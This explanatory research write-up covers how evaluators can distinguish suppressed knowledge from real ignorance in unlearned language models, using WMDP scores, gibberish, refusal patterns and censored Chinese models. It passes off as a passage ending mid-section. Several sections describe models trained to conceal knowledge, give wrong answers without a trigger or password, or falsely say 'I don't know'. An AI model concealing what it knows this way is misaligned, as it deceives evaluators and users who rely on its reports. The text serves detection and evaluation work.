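An experiment from 2026 compared six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the WMDP biology questions, on which the original model scored 73.2%. Each version came from a different unlearning method. Two of the methods add ILU, a technique meant to make unlearning survive later training, and another is IDK-AP, a form of IDK training. The experimenter then trained every version on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and tested it again. The experimenter also used MMLU, a general-knowledge test, to check overall ability.

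| Method | WMDP biology, unlearned | WMDP biology, after arithmetic | MMLU, unlearned | MMLU, after arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1% | 69.5% | 62.5% | 59.2% |
| RMU with ILU | 34.0% | 57.8% | 65.3% | 59.4% |
| NPO | 26.8% | 49.3% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| NPO with ILU | 27.2% | 44.3% | 54.7% | 57.1% |
| GradDiff | 26.4% | 54.1% | 24.9% | 54.7% |
| IDK-AP | 35.2% | 40.4% | 47.3% | 41.1% |

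On the full set of 1,273 questions, a score of 22.2% or lower is significantly below chance at the 1% level. None of the six came close, so the test would have missed all of them.

At least some of these models still had much of their biology knowledge. Arithmetic problems cannot teach a model virology, yet training on them returned the RMU version almost to its original score. The GradDiff result is harder to interpret because that version also scored at chance on MMLU before the arithmetic training and recovered there too. Its biology score may have risen because the training repaired general damage to the model.

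The recovered scores also overstate how much usable knowledge came back. The experimenter had also recovered answers by removing part of the models' internal activity, and read a sample of the explanations given with the newly correct answers. Only 40% of the explanations from the RMU version and 47% of those from RMU with ILU supported the answer. The rest contradicted the answer, did not support it or made no sense. A smaller check after the arithmetic training found a similar pattern. But some of this confusion comes from the unlearned models themselves, because even for questions they had answered correctly throughout, only 63% and 60% of the explanations, respectively, were sound.

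None of the six unlearned models scored below chance, but six is a small sample, and the true share that would do so could be as high as 39%. If the share is 5% and the false-alarm rate is 1%, a suppressed model is five times as likely as one that never learned the material to score just under the cut-off. A much lower score would be stronger evidence of suppression. But a score that isn't below the cut-off would lower the probability of suppression only from 50% to 49%.

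There seems to be no clear published example of an unlearned model that scores significantly below 25% on WMDP. O'Brien and colleagues' lowest score for a model with circuit breaking is 24.4% on the cloze questions, or 263 right when guessing would give 269. Luck could easily explain that difference.

One possible reason is that developers often aim for chance. *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (2024) counts accuracy close to 25% as success. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) instead treats a lower WMDP score as a sign of stronger unlearning and sets no floor. A researcher using that measure could report a score of 15% as an especially good result without noticing what a score below chance implies.

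The questions themselves can also keep scores up. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) had people rate 128 of the WMDP computer-security questions and found that 20 did not test dangerous knowledge. Its model, Gemma 2 9B, scored 58% before unlearning. If the unlearned model kept that accuracy on the 20 harmless questions and guessed on the other 108, it would score

(108 × 0.25 + 20 × 0.58) ÷ 128 ≈ 30%

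On the full computer-security test of about 1,990 questions, the same mixture would hide much of the avoidance, because the total would be significantly below chance only if the model scored about 16% or less on the dangerous questions.

*SHRED* (2026) found a related mismatch between the questions and the standard WMDP forget set. Only 46.1% of the right answers in computer security share a long keyword with the documents the model is supposed to forget. The figure for biology is 92.9%, but many of the matches are coincidental. A model may therefore answer some questions from knowledge that the unlearning never targeted.

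### Training that could push a score below chance

NPO and GradDiff are the most likely to push a score below chance because they train directly against the right answer. RMU, circuit breaking and IDK training should leave the score near chance.

Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 70% and each of the three wrong options 10%. Suppose also that NPO training lowers the right option's probability and the lost probability spreads evenly over the other three. All four options reach 25% when the right one has fallen to 0.36 of its original probability. The model's answers then look like guesses, but with β = 1, NPO still pushes the right option's probability down at about half the original strength. If training continues, the right option becomes the least likely of the four and the model stops choosing it. GradDiff's push does not weaken in this way as the probability falls,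 so it should overshoot even more easily.

A below-chance score requires the forget set to contain the questions in roughly the form that the evaluator uses, but forget sets usually contain ordinary documents. Training a model to unlearn a paragraph about Oduya's childhood makes it less likely to reproduce that paragraph, but may have little effect on whether it chooses option B when B is Tallow Bay. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* found that GradDiff worked best when the unlearning data and the test were both multiple-choice and the loss covered only the answer. An evaluator is therefore most likely to see a below-chance score if the developer trained on the test questions or close copies of them.

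Training on wrong answers could also push scores below chance. One method in the same experiments rewrites every wrong option as a plain statement and trains the model on all of them. If this worked perfectly, the model would divide its choices among the three wrong options and score close to 0%. But the method reduced accuracy less than RMU or GradDiff did, perhaps because the training used plain statements and the test used multiple-choice questions.

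A model that avoids the right answers has not forgotten them. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* proposes a strict definition under which unlearning has removed a fact only if the model's weights would be the same if the fact were different. Its example is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If a model reliably avoids 1948 because that is the right answer, anyone who knows this can work out the answer from the model's responses. A score below chance is therefore a mistake by the developer as well as a sign of suppression.

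### Innocent causes of a low score

Position bias can lower a score if the right answers are unevenly spread across the letters. If only 20% of them are at A, a model that always answers A will get about 174 of the 868 questions right, which is below the cut-off of 187. Rotating the right answer through all four positions solves this. The evaluator should also avoid choosing subsets after seeing the results. Llama-3-8B's 4.3% on questions with the answer at A would look like avoidance to anyone who saw only those questions.

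A scoring program that counts every reply without a recognisable letter as wrong can produce a low score by itself. The arithmetic is the same as for deliberate misses, so a guessing model will reach the cut-off on average if the program cannot read 14% of its replies. In Cacioli's experiment with the two Llama models, at most 0.15% of replies were unreadable. The share could be far higher for a model that often says "I don't know" or writes gibberish. The usual WMDP scoring avoids the problem by comparing the probabilities of the four letters, which always gives an answer. An evaluator who sees only text should report unreadable replies and refusals separately.

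Trick questions and popular misconceptions are harder to rule out, because they can mislead a model that knows a little about the topic. For example, someone with a vague knowledge of geography will probably name the Sahara, not Antarctica, as the largest desert on Earth. A poorly informed model would score below chance on a test full of such questions. Data filtering might make this more likely if it removed specialist papers but left news stories that repeat the misconception. The overall scores of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models are well above 25% and show no sign of this, but another topic or test could be different.

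Language models make systematic errors of this kind. *Second Language Acquisition of Neural Language Models* (2023) discusses grammar tests in which a model must prefer a correct sentence to an incorrect one, so guessing would score 50%. Models that follow word order when the rule depends on sentence structure can score close to 0%. They do so because they learned a different rule, not because anyone trained them to hide the correct one.

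Answering habits can have the same effect. Farrell and colleagues found that gemma-2b-it tends to choose "All of the above" even when it is listed first. This raises its score on WMDP biology, where such options are usually right, but would lower its score on a test that used them as wrong answers.

The wrong answers can help an evaluator tell why a model scores below chance. If the evaluator shuffles the options several times, a model with a position bias will tend to keep the same letter, while a model with a misconception will tend to keep the same wrong answer. A model trained on all the wrong options should spread its choices among them. But a model trained only to avoid the right answer may settle on the next most plausible one, which looks just like a misconception. To distinguish these two cases, the evaluator needs to put the same questions to a model that never learned the topic,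 or at least to several weaker models, and discard any question on which they also score below chance.

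## Reading free-text answers for gibberish

A multiple-choice test only records which of four letters a model favours, so it can miss much of what unlearning has done. When asked to write a sentence or two, some unlearned models produce broken text on the forgotten topic and ordinary text on everything else. If a model writes normally about cheese-making and diesel engines but answers every question about beekeeping with "The" and a long run of blank lines, ignorance doesn't seem a likely cause. The unlearning method RMU is a known cause of such output, and researchers understand fairly well how it produces it.

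### How RMU breaks the text

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer reads a running list of numbers, the residual stream, and adds a contribution that all later layers receive. At one chosen layer, RMU training pushes this stream towards a large fixed vector on the forget set and holds it steady on the retain set, so the model learns to add the vector only when it recognises the topic.

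In *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, Arditi and Chughtai compared the original Zephyr-7B with the version that Li and colleagues released after RMU. On hazardous prompts, the two models' activations were close until layer 8, where training had applied the loss. At that layer they diverged sharply, and the RMU version's activations became much larger.

Later layers rescale their input to a standard size before using it, so adding a very large vector shrinks everything else in the input. If the added vector is ten times as long as the original activity and at right angles to it, rescaling leaves the original at about a tenth of its normal strength. The later layers then predict the next word from an input that contains little about the question. Each bad word also becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next one. The RMU model began its answer to a question about a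 feature of a common processor design with "Some, such as as in U, that is to be a after".

On other subjects the model adds no such vector and writes normally. Gandikota and colleagues found that the same RMU model scored 7.2 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a conversation test, compared with 7.3 for the original.

Arditi and Chughtai then tried to undo the effect. They estimated the added vector separately for biology and computer security, by averaging the difference between the two models' activity on hazardous prompts, and blocked the RMU model from writing in either of the two resulting directions. The model became mostly coherent again and recovered about 71% of its lost score on the WMDP biology questions and 45% on the computer-security ones. Applied to the scores that Gandikota and colleagues measured, those recoveries would raise biology from 30.5% to about 55% (the original model scored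 64.4%) and computer security from 27.3% to about 35% (the original scored 44.3%).

So the added vector accounts for only part of the loss. Arditi and Chughtai suspect that RMU changes neurons that used to help with the topic so that they write the vector instead. Blocking the vector would then not restore those neurons' original function. The pair's preliminary checks were inconclusive.

Perhaps ten of the roughly 24 recovered points could reflect a restored ability to use clues in the options rather than knowledge, since O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models scored about 40% on the same biology questions, although this compares different models. The repaired model's text could also mislead an evaluator. On one biology question that the original model had answered specifically, the repaired model replied in good English that no such thing was known, which looks just like ignorance.

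### What never-learned models write

A model that never learned about beekeeping can still write English, so its answers about beekeeping should be fluent but vague, wrong or invented. Most of the published samples fit this description.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web text with medical content filtered out. One filter discarded whole documents. Two others worked on individual tokens. Masking let the model read medical tokens without learning to predict them, and removal replaced those tokens with a placeholder. Rathi and Radford then trained the largest models to chat and published those models' answers to five randomly chosen health questions.

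Many of the answers are readable and badly wrong. When asked how adults get botulism, the masking model listed "Bullying, peer pressure, and social media" as causes. The document-filtered model answered that a cold typically occurs when the temperature is below 40°F.

Other answers become repetitive. The removal model's answer about botulism keeps returning to the phrase "cell division", and an answer about bone cysts ends by repeating "bacteria". Rathi and Radford had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether each answer was fluent English, regardless of whether it made sense. The token-filtered models passed about a quarter to a third as often as the unfiltered model. All the models did about equally well on general instructions unrelated to medicine.

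This is a fairly serious false alarm for gibberish as a sign of unlearning, because the text broke down on one topic and stayed normal elsewhere without any unlearning. The problem probably matters less for large models. These models were very small by current standards, and the damage was milder with document filtering, which O'Brien and colleagues used. A large model that had never read about medicine would probably write fluent nonsense. But an evaluator who finds loops in a small model's answers shouldn't assume that someone trained it to forget.

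### Answers without a valid letter

Gibberish also affects multiple-choice tests if the evaluator lets the model write its own answer. Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, counted an answer as valid only if the first token the model produced was A, B, C or D. They gave every invalid answer the score for random guessing, so the overall score is:

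(share valid × accuracy on valid answers) + (share invalid × 25%)

On the WMDP biology questions, about 40% of the RMU model's answers were valid, and about 40% of those were correct. ELM gave valid answers 90% of the time, with an accuracy of around 30%. The totals are almost the same:

RMU: 0.40 × 40% + 0.60 × 25% = 31%

ELM: 0.90 × 30% + 0.10 × 25% = 29.5%

The unrounded figures for RMU, 36.9% valid and 38.7% correct, give a total of 30.1%. An evaluator who saw only the totals would think the two methods had the same effect on the model.

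The RMU model could follow the format on other subjects. On a 100-question sample of MMLU, 95% of its answers were valid. The gap between 95% and 37% is good evidence that the damage was specific to the topic.

If Jang and colleagues had counted invalid answers as wrong, the RMU model would have scored 14.3%. This is far below 22.2%, the cut-off for a below-chance score, so the model would have appeared to be avoiding the right answers.

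The 38.7% accuracy on valid answers is limited evidence that unlearning hides knowledge at the output and leaves it in place. Jang and colleagues take it as some support for that idea, but it is well below the original Zephyr-7B's 66.5%, and O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did about as well on the full set of questions. The invalid answers did not conceal correct choices either. When Jang and colleagues ignored the text and took the most probable of the four letters, the model was right on 25.2% of the questions it had answered invalidly, about the 25% expected from guessing.

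Some invalid answers are refusals, or explanations that start before the answer letter, rather than gibberish. The share of valid answers also depends on how the evaluator words the question. It fell to 23% when Jang and colleagues rewrote the questions as conversations and rose to 52% in one of their translations. They did not test a model trained on filtered data, so it is unknown how often a low share would wrongly suggest suppression in a model that never learned the material.

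### Damage to one topic or to everything

Gibberish points to suppression of a topic only if the model writes normally about other things. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) gives an extreme example of general damage. After gradient ascent (the forget half of GradDiff, used alone), the model repeated the word "always" in answer to questions from the forget set, the retain set, and sets about real authors and the world. This model would fail a biology test, but we couldn't infer anything about biology in particular from that failure.

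*RA$^2$* (2026) reports similar results for short answers to harmless questions based on MMLU. Gradient ascent and GradDiff gave degenerate text throughout, while RMU gave no empty, extremely short or highly repetitive answers.

NPO does less general damage, but its effects can still spread beyond the forget set. Feng and colleagues tested how hard it was to make several unlearned models generate given text about chemistry, which none of the forget sets covered. The NPO models, trained to forget biology or computer security, tended to do worse than the original model, while an RMU model stayed close to it. An NPO model that writes poorly on every subject has probably had too much training, and an evaluator can't tell from its gibberish which topic the developer meant to remove.

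How much damage RMU does depends on the model. It left Zephyr-7B nearly intact but damaged Mistral-7B almost everywhere. When Gandikota and colleagues applied it to Mistral-7B, the model's MMLU score fell from 59.7% to 27.1%, close to guessing, and its MT-Bench score fell from 3.2 to 1.0.

### Measuring gibberish

Reading the answers is the best start, but an evaluator with hundreds of them also needs numbers. The simplest measure is repetition, the share of all runs of four consecutive words in an answer taken up by the most common run. A 20-word answer has 17 such runs. If they all differ, the share is 1/17, or about 6%, and if the answer is "always" twenty times, it is 100%. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) combines this measure with a classifier trained to recognise gibberish and a search for stock refusal phrases. It also warns that a standard forgetting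 score can't detect degenerate text, which scores well because it doesn't reproduce the forgotten answer.

Evaluators can detect word salad that doesn't repeat by measuring its perplexity under a second model. Gandikota and colleagues had each unlearned model write up to 500 tokens in response to WMDP questions, then measured the text's perplexity under Llama-3.1-8B. But repeated text is very predictable, so a badly damaged model that loops can get a good score. After RMU, the perplexity of Llama-3-8B's text fell from 9.1 to 4.1, which would normally suggest better writing, but the model's MT-Bench score fell from 5.6 to 3.9. Fluent text can also have high perplexity if its claims are improbable under a second model that has learned the subject. Evaluators should therefore report perplexity alongside a measure of repetition.

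Some services report the probability a model gives to text the user supplies, which allows a test that doesn't depend on what the model writes. Rathi and Radford applied RMU to unfiltered models and measured their loss on real medical text, where a higher loss means the model gave the text a lower probability. The RMU model's loss started about three times as high as that of the model trained with token removal, even though medical text was unfamiliar to that model. Comparing losses is therefore a promising way to tell suppressed knowledge from knowledge that was never learned, but the evidence comes from one set of experiments with small models and a long run of RMU training.

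All these measures need matched controls. For beekeeping, the controls could be equally technical questions about cheese-making and diesel engines. Closely related subjects make poor controls because damage spreads to them. *CRISP* (2025) found that models unlearned with RMU or ELM often produced repetitive or incoherent text on harmless prompts that mentioned concepts from the WMDP biology questions.

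Ordinary controls would not have caught Rathi and Radford's false alarm, since their filtered models wrote normally about everything except medicine. Questions full of invented jargon might have caught it. An evaluator could make up a craft, with its own tools and materials, and ask about it in the same style as the real questions. If the model loops there too, it probably breaks down on any unfamiliar vocabulary. If it writes fluently about the imaginary craft but produces gibberish about beekeeping, unfamiliarity is a poor explanation for the gibberish.

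### Unlearning that stays readable

Many suppressed models never write gibberish. IDK training, refusal training and ELM are all designed to produce fluent answers. Small models need extra help to stay fluent under ELM, so Gandikota and colleagues added a fluency term to the loss. Without it, the perplexity of Zephyr-7B's text rose from 11.0 to 29.8. Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3-70B stayed fluent without the term, so larger models may write gibberish less often after suppression.

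ELM's text can still be odd. One sample answer to a biology question drifts into remarks about a video game, and another turns into a list of quotations with doubtful attributions. The first also mentions "the novice writer", which apparently echoes the prefix used in training. A model that had never learned the topic would be more likely to attempt an answer, though some of Rathi and Radford's filtered models also wandered off the subject.

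Changes to RMU can also make its output more readable. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) steers the model's activations towards a vector that represents a meaningful concept instead of a random vector. The text on WMDP topics often became more coherent, but the text on MMLU topics got somewhat worse. *CRISP* kept its models fluent on subjects close to the forgotten topic. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) aims to make factual words unlikely while keeping grammatical words likely.

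Unlearning methods that eventually make a model produce gibberish may suppress the target first. Makovska and Fletcher (2026), in *Between Suppression and Collapse*, tracked this through training. They tried to remove two political narratives: that NATO expansion forced Russia into war against Ukraine, and that the United States exploits Taiwan and will abandon it. They used four models of around 12 billion parameters, up to four languages and four unlearning methods, including gradient ascent, GradDiff and NPO. They saved a copy of each model every ten steps, for up to 260 steps.

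Their test, LENS, asks about a narrative directly, then as a claim that other people make, then in comparison with another explanation. To choose the best copy, they used this score:

SCE = s × (1 − g)²

Here s is the proportional fall in answers that endorse the narrative, and g is the share of answers that are empty, repetitive or otherwise unusable. In the paper's example, 40 of 50 answers endorse the narrative before unlearning. Afterwards, 10 usable answers still do, and 5 of the 50 are unusable. So s is 0.75, g is 0.10, and the score is 0.75 × 0.9² ≈ 0.61. Squaring 1 − g keeps a method from scoring well by breaking the model.

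Early copies usually still endorsed the narrative, while late copies often stopped endorsing it mainly because their text had broken down. Many models had copies in between that had largely dropped the narrative and still wrote usable answers. With NPO, the selected copies endorsed the Ukraine narrative 55% less often on direct questions, and 3.5% of their answers across the three kinds of question were unusable. For the Taiwan narrative, the figures were 57% and 1.0%.

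These were the best copies, so their low rates of gibberish show what a careful developer could achieve, and an average training run would produce more. Facts may also behave differently from narratives, because a model that drops one explanation of a war can offer another, but a birthplace has only one correct answer.

Evaluators can miss a collapse if they check only a few answers. Makovska and Fletcher chose each copy on the basis of only 15 answers, and one copy of Gemma-12B that they selected this way gave unusable answers 72% of the time when they tested it on 150. Evaluators can also miss a collapse if their controls are all multiple-choice, so the controls should include free-text questions. A copy of another model, TAIDE-Gemma, lost only 0.7 points on a small set of MMLU questions, but its perplexity on ordinary reference answers rose from about 1.9 to 445.

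The absence of gibberish is weak evidence against suppression. Suppose, using invented figures, that 30% of models whose knowledge of a topic was suppressed write gibberish only on that topic, as do 2% of models that never learned it. Finding such gibberish would raise a 50% probability of suppression to about 94%, but finding none would lower it only to about 42%.

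## Telling a refusal from ignorance

Many suppressed models reply in good English that they can't help. A model asked where Maren Oduya was born might reply this way for three reasons. The developer may have trained it to openly decline questions about her, the developer may have trained it to say "I don't know", or the model may really not know.

A model trained to say "I don't know" can use the same words as a model that never learned the answer. *Distinguishable Deletion* lists stock answers for "I don't know" (IDK) training that include "I haven't learned about that topic" and "That hasn't been included in my training data". An evaluator therefore can't rely on a model's claim that it never learned something, and has to look at which questions it declines and which it answers.

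### How developers train a model to decline

Refusal training pairs requests that the model should decline with refusals, and usually includes some ordinary requests with helpful answers. The examples don't mark which part of a bad request makes it bad. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* that the model therefore also learns to refuse in response to harmless parts of the request, such as "create a video" or "can you help me".

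They tested this by rewriting harmful training requests to be harmless while keeping as much of the wording as possible. For example, a request about stealing documents from a filing cabinet became one about retrieving them legally. Before refusal training, an uncensored version of Llama-3-8B refused 3.6% of these harmless requests. After training on only harmful requests, it refused all of them. When ordinary requests carried four-fifths of the weight in training, it refused 71.4%, and 45.4% of versions that kept less of the original wording.

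IDK training can also cover the reasoning that some models write before answering. *R-TOFU* (2025) got its best results from IDK training by teaching the model a plausible line of reasoning that ends in uncertainty, so reading the reasoning may not reveal a trained denial.

Losing access to knowledge doesn't by itself make a model admit ignorance. In *Unlearners Can Lie*, the original model declined 1.9% of open questions about the WMDP biology material, and the RMU version declined 1.4%, although RMU had suppressed the knowledge. Adding IDK training after RMU raised the rate to 63.4%.

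### What models do when they don't know

Models often invent an answer. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) created 62,411 nonexistent terms and names by recombining parts of real ones, and checked that none appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. They then asked models whether these things existed, what they meant, and when and where they originated. Of the six small models they tested on the full set, Llama 3.1 8B invented information 7.3% of the time and Gemma 3 12B 73.3%.

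How often a model admits ignorance depends heavily on the type of question. On a sample of the invented terms, the newer Gemini 3.6 Flash wrongly said a term existed only 6.3% of the time when asked whether it did, but gave a meaning 41.6% of the time when asked for one. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found similar variation across 20 sets of questions. Models declined nearly every time they should have on one set and almost never on another. Larger models were no better at declining, and training in reasoning made models worse at it.

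A model that never learned about beekeeping should sometimes invent answers and sometimes admit it doesn't know, in roughly the same proportions as on other unfamiliar subjects. If it often invents answers on those subjects but responds to every beekeeping question with "I don't know", training aimed at beekeeping is a more likely explanation than ignorance.

Honest admissions should also depend on how sure the model is. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested this with 1,000 hard factual questions. They first made GPT-4o choose among four answers and recorded the probability of its choice, adjusted to match its actual accuracy. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option to decline and a prompt that urged caution. GPT-4o declined 56.6% of them, and its earlier confidence predicted which ones about ten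 times as strongly as the question's difficulty, its topic or the availability of relevant outside information. Their fitted curve is roughly

share declined = 1 / (1 + e^((c − 0.77)/0.20))

where c is the model's confidence, from 0 to 1. The curve gives about 34% declined at a confidence of 0.9 and 86% at 0.4. The link also seems to be causal. When Kumaran and colleagues weakened or strengthened the internal signal of confidence in Gemma 3 27B, the share it declined ranged from 66.5% down to 7.0%.

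However, *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that models' ratings of question difficulty only weakly predict their own mistakes. This fits an older result by Kadavath and colleagues. According to the summary in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), models' confidence partly matched their accuracy, but they were overconfident on especially hard tasks.

The wording of the prompt can also outweigh other influences on whether a model declines to answer. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of small open models. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average share of questions they declined from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the required confidence stated in the prompt from 50% to 90% lowered the share by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have increased it. Larger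 models may do better, since Moon cites an earlier test in which four leading models declined more often as the required confidence rose.

Honest uncertainty is loosely correlated with question difficulty. An evaluator should first measure how the same model behaves on other topics. The questions should vary widely in difficulty, and the rest of the prompt should stay the same throughout.

### Comparisons an evaluator can make

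| Comparison | Model that never learned the topic | Model trained to decline the topic |
|---|---|---|
| Real and invented items within the topic | Treats both alike | Declines both, or mainly the real ones |
| Invented items within the topic and outside it | Treats both alike | Declines mainly those within it |
| Easy and hard questions | Answers more of the easy ones | Declines both in the same words |
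| Harmless tasks with and without the topic's vocabulary | Does both | Declines more of those with the vocabulary |
| Free answers and forced choices | Does no better than an ignorant model when forced to choose | May do much better than that |

A model that never learned about hive diseases should respond similarly to a real disease and an invented one. Jung and Gonen found support for this across 64 combinations of model, question type and item type. The rate at which models declined to answer questions about invented items correlated at 0.78 with the rate for rare real items, but at only 0.31 with the rate for common ones. Replies about rare and invented items were also worded similarly, mostly expressing doubt about the item itself. Replies about common items more often accepted that the item existed and declined only to give the detail.

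If a model declines questions about real hive diseases but invents symptoms for fake ones, it can tell the two apart, which takes some knowledge. That knowledge may be slight, since a filter can remove the details of diseases from the training data but leave their names. The fake names may also be easy to spot. Human raters judged Jung and Gonen's invented names of events and works less specific than rare real ones, though they saw no such difference for technical terms. Asking an ordinary model of similar size the same questions would show whether the fakes are too obvious.

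If a model responds the same way to real and fake hive diseases, it may not know the real ones, or it may be following a rule that covers the whole topic. Asking about invented items from other fields can separate these explanations. A model that declines every question about fake hive diseases but describes fake faults in cheese is reacting to the topic, since fake diseases have no real symptoms for it to hide.

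Comparing a model's answers to easy and hard questions can help tell a refusal from ignorance. Nearly every question on a topic is hard for a model that never learned it, so the easy ones should cover facts that often appear outside specialist writing, such as whether bees make honey. A model trained without beekeeping manuals should still answer that correctly. If it declines the question in the same words as one about an obscure parasite, it is probably following a rule. A very broad filter could cause a false alarm by removing even casual mentions from the training data, but the model would then be unusually ignorant of everyday facts.

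Harmless tasks that use the topic's vocabulary can help tell a refusal from ignorance, and the best ones need no knowledge of the topic. If a beekeeper buys six smokers at £12 each, any model that can multiply can work out the total cost, so ignorance of beekeeping can't explain a refusal.

This comparison works well when the training was crude. Even before Xue and colleagues trained it further, the released assistant Llama-2-7B-Chat refused 22.2% of their harmless requests but only 3.2% of the versions furthest from the original wording. Careful training causes far fewer refusals on neighbouring subjects. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) trained a model to answer "No idea" on chosen historical topics, then asked 400 questions about neighbouring subjects in ten wordings each. Refusals and fragments of refusals made up 4.2% of the answers, ranging from 0.5% for space missions to 9.0% for questions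 close to the Cod Wars, a fishing dispute between Britain and Iceland. The unlearning process had also trained the model to answer these 400 questions, so the effect on neighbouring questions outside that training could be larger.

*Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) reports that a single word can make a model decline a harmless request, so a refusal may be unrelated to the topic. The paper recommends that safety evaluations control for vocabulary. An evaluator can do this by putting the suspect words into unrelated requests and trying those requests on several models.

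A model's free-text refusals can look alike whether it lacks the knowledge or is withholding it. Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026) show this in *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning*. They taught Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images and text, about fictitious people. They then trained one copy to forget the answers and admit ignorance, and another only to admit ignorance. A language model graded the two copies' admissions similarly, at 4.4 and 4.1 out of 5. But on four-option questions with no way to decline, the first copy chose correctly 15.8% of the time and the second 50.0%.

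The copy trained only to admit ignorance still had much of the knowledge. The other copy scored 15.8%, which is below chance, but rotating the answer options raised its average to 27.7%, so the low score came mostly from a bias toward certain answer positions.

Results on WMDP are less consistent. Fan and colleagues found that the share of free-text answers containing the correct fact fell from 0.70 to 0.07 after IDK-AP, the form of IDK training tested earlier. Multiple-choice accuracy fell less than it did with other families of methods. *Unlearners Can Lie* also found that an IDK-AP model kept a high multiple-choice score on questions it declined in free text. But the IDK-AP model in the arithmetic experiment scored lower on the biology questions than O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, perhaps because its developer trained it harder. A forced choice would not have shown whether that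 model still had the knowledge.

If a multiple-choice question includes "I don't know" as a fifth option, a model may pick it because of its position rather than its meaning. In *Unlearners Can Lie*, models unlearned with NPO and similar methods often chose "I don't know" when it was always option E, but they chose E about as often when it read "I like the weather in California". When the experimenters shuffled the options, the NPO model picked "I don't know" 19.2% of the time and the irrelevant sentence 17.7%, close to the 20% expected from guessing.

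If the service reports answer probabilities, an evaluator can copy Kumaran and colleagues' design, which first forces the model to choose an answer and then gives it the option to decline. An honest model should mostly decline questions where its forced choice had a low probability. If it declines many questions where its choice was correct and had a high probability, it is withholding what it knows.

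### Hidden answers and unknown ones

A model can also conceal knowledge by giving a wrong answer instead of declining. Dingeto adapted the Concealed Information Test, in which police show a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and check for a stronger reaction to it. The main version requires access to the model's internal activity, which an outside evaluator doesn't have, but Dingeto also measured how much the model's outward behaviour reveals.

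The experiment used three alteredversions of Gemma 2 9B. Dingeto trained one to answer correctly only when a trigger came before the question. Other researchers built the other two. One was password-locked, so it performed properly only when the prompt contained a password, and the other had undergone circuit breaking. A question counted as hidden if the original model answered it correctly in every rotation of the options and the altered model got it wrong. It counted as unknown if the original model got it wrong in at least one rotation.

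Dingeto scored each detector by the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen hidden question gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen unknown one, so random guessing gives 0.5.

| Model | Text alone | Outward behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to answer wrongly without a trigger | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Password-locked | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Circuit breaking | 0.62 | 0.86 |

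Detecting the first model from text alone worked barely better than guessing. The behavioural detector did better because it could use the model's answer probabilities, and the other two models gave their wrong answers with low confidence.

That clue disappears when a model conceals its knowledge confidently. Suppose a model gives its chosen option a probability of 90% and splits the rest evenly. The probabilities have the same shape whether that option is right or wrong, so a detector that uses only the shape can't distinguish a confident lie from a confident honest answer. In a separate experiment, Dingeto told Gemma 2 9B to answer falsely and compared those answers with its honest answers to the same questions. As confidence in the false answers rose, the behavioural detector's AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.68.

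An outside evaluator would probably do worse than these figures suggest. The "hidden" and "unknown" labels came from the original model, which outsiders rarely have. The unknown questions were also ones that an otherwise well-informed model missed, and a model that never learned the topic at all might answer differently.

### Censored facts in released models

Political censorship provides examples of suppressed knowledge that researchers did not have to create. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studied Qwen3 models from the Chinese company Alibaba. When asked about subjects that China censors, including Falun Gong, the Uyghurs and the protests at Tiananmen Square in 1989, the models often refused, changed the subject or stated falsehoods. But they sometimes answered the same questions correctly and specifically, so they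 had learned at least some of the facts. They could also tell which of their own answers were false almost as well as an uncensored model could.

We can't tell from the study how common this is, because the team chose the 100 questions out of 960 that got the least accurate answers. Mixed answers alone also don't prove that anyone trained the models to suppress the facts, since a model trained on both official denials and independent reporting might sometimes repeat one and sometimes the other. The refusals make deliberate training more likely, because a model doesn't usually learn to refuse a subject just from training on conflicting accounts of it.

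Counting refusals would miss most of this censorship. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek on 646 politically sensitive topics, and only 12 produced an error or an empty reply. More often, the final answer left out or reframed material that the model had included in its visible reasoning. Correct facts that appear in the reasoning but are missing from the answer are strong evidence of suppression, because a model that never learned them could hardly have written them. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) describes a similar shift from refusing to reframing in models that handle images.

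Framing may affect even the probabilities a model gives to answers. In *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters* (2026), a model with 8 billion parameters gave a much higher probability to a neutral true statement about the army's deployment at Tiananmen than to false alternatives. When the true statement was that China censors discussion of the massacre, the model favored a false alternative by just as much. But these are different facts, so the model may have learned one better than the other.

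Matched controls also help here. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), which tests whether models will help with propaganda, added 50 factual claims critical of China to find out whether models were refusing harm or avoiding a subject. For ten of the 19 models tested, compliance was less than 10 percentage points lower on these claims than on harmless political ones. The results for models from two Chinese developers indicated that part of their apparent caution was censorship.

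### A refusal without knowledge behind it

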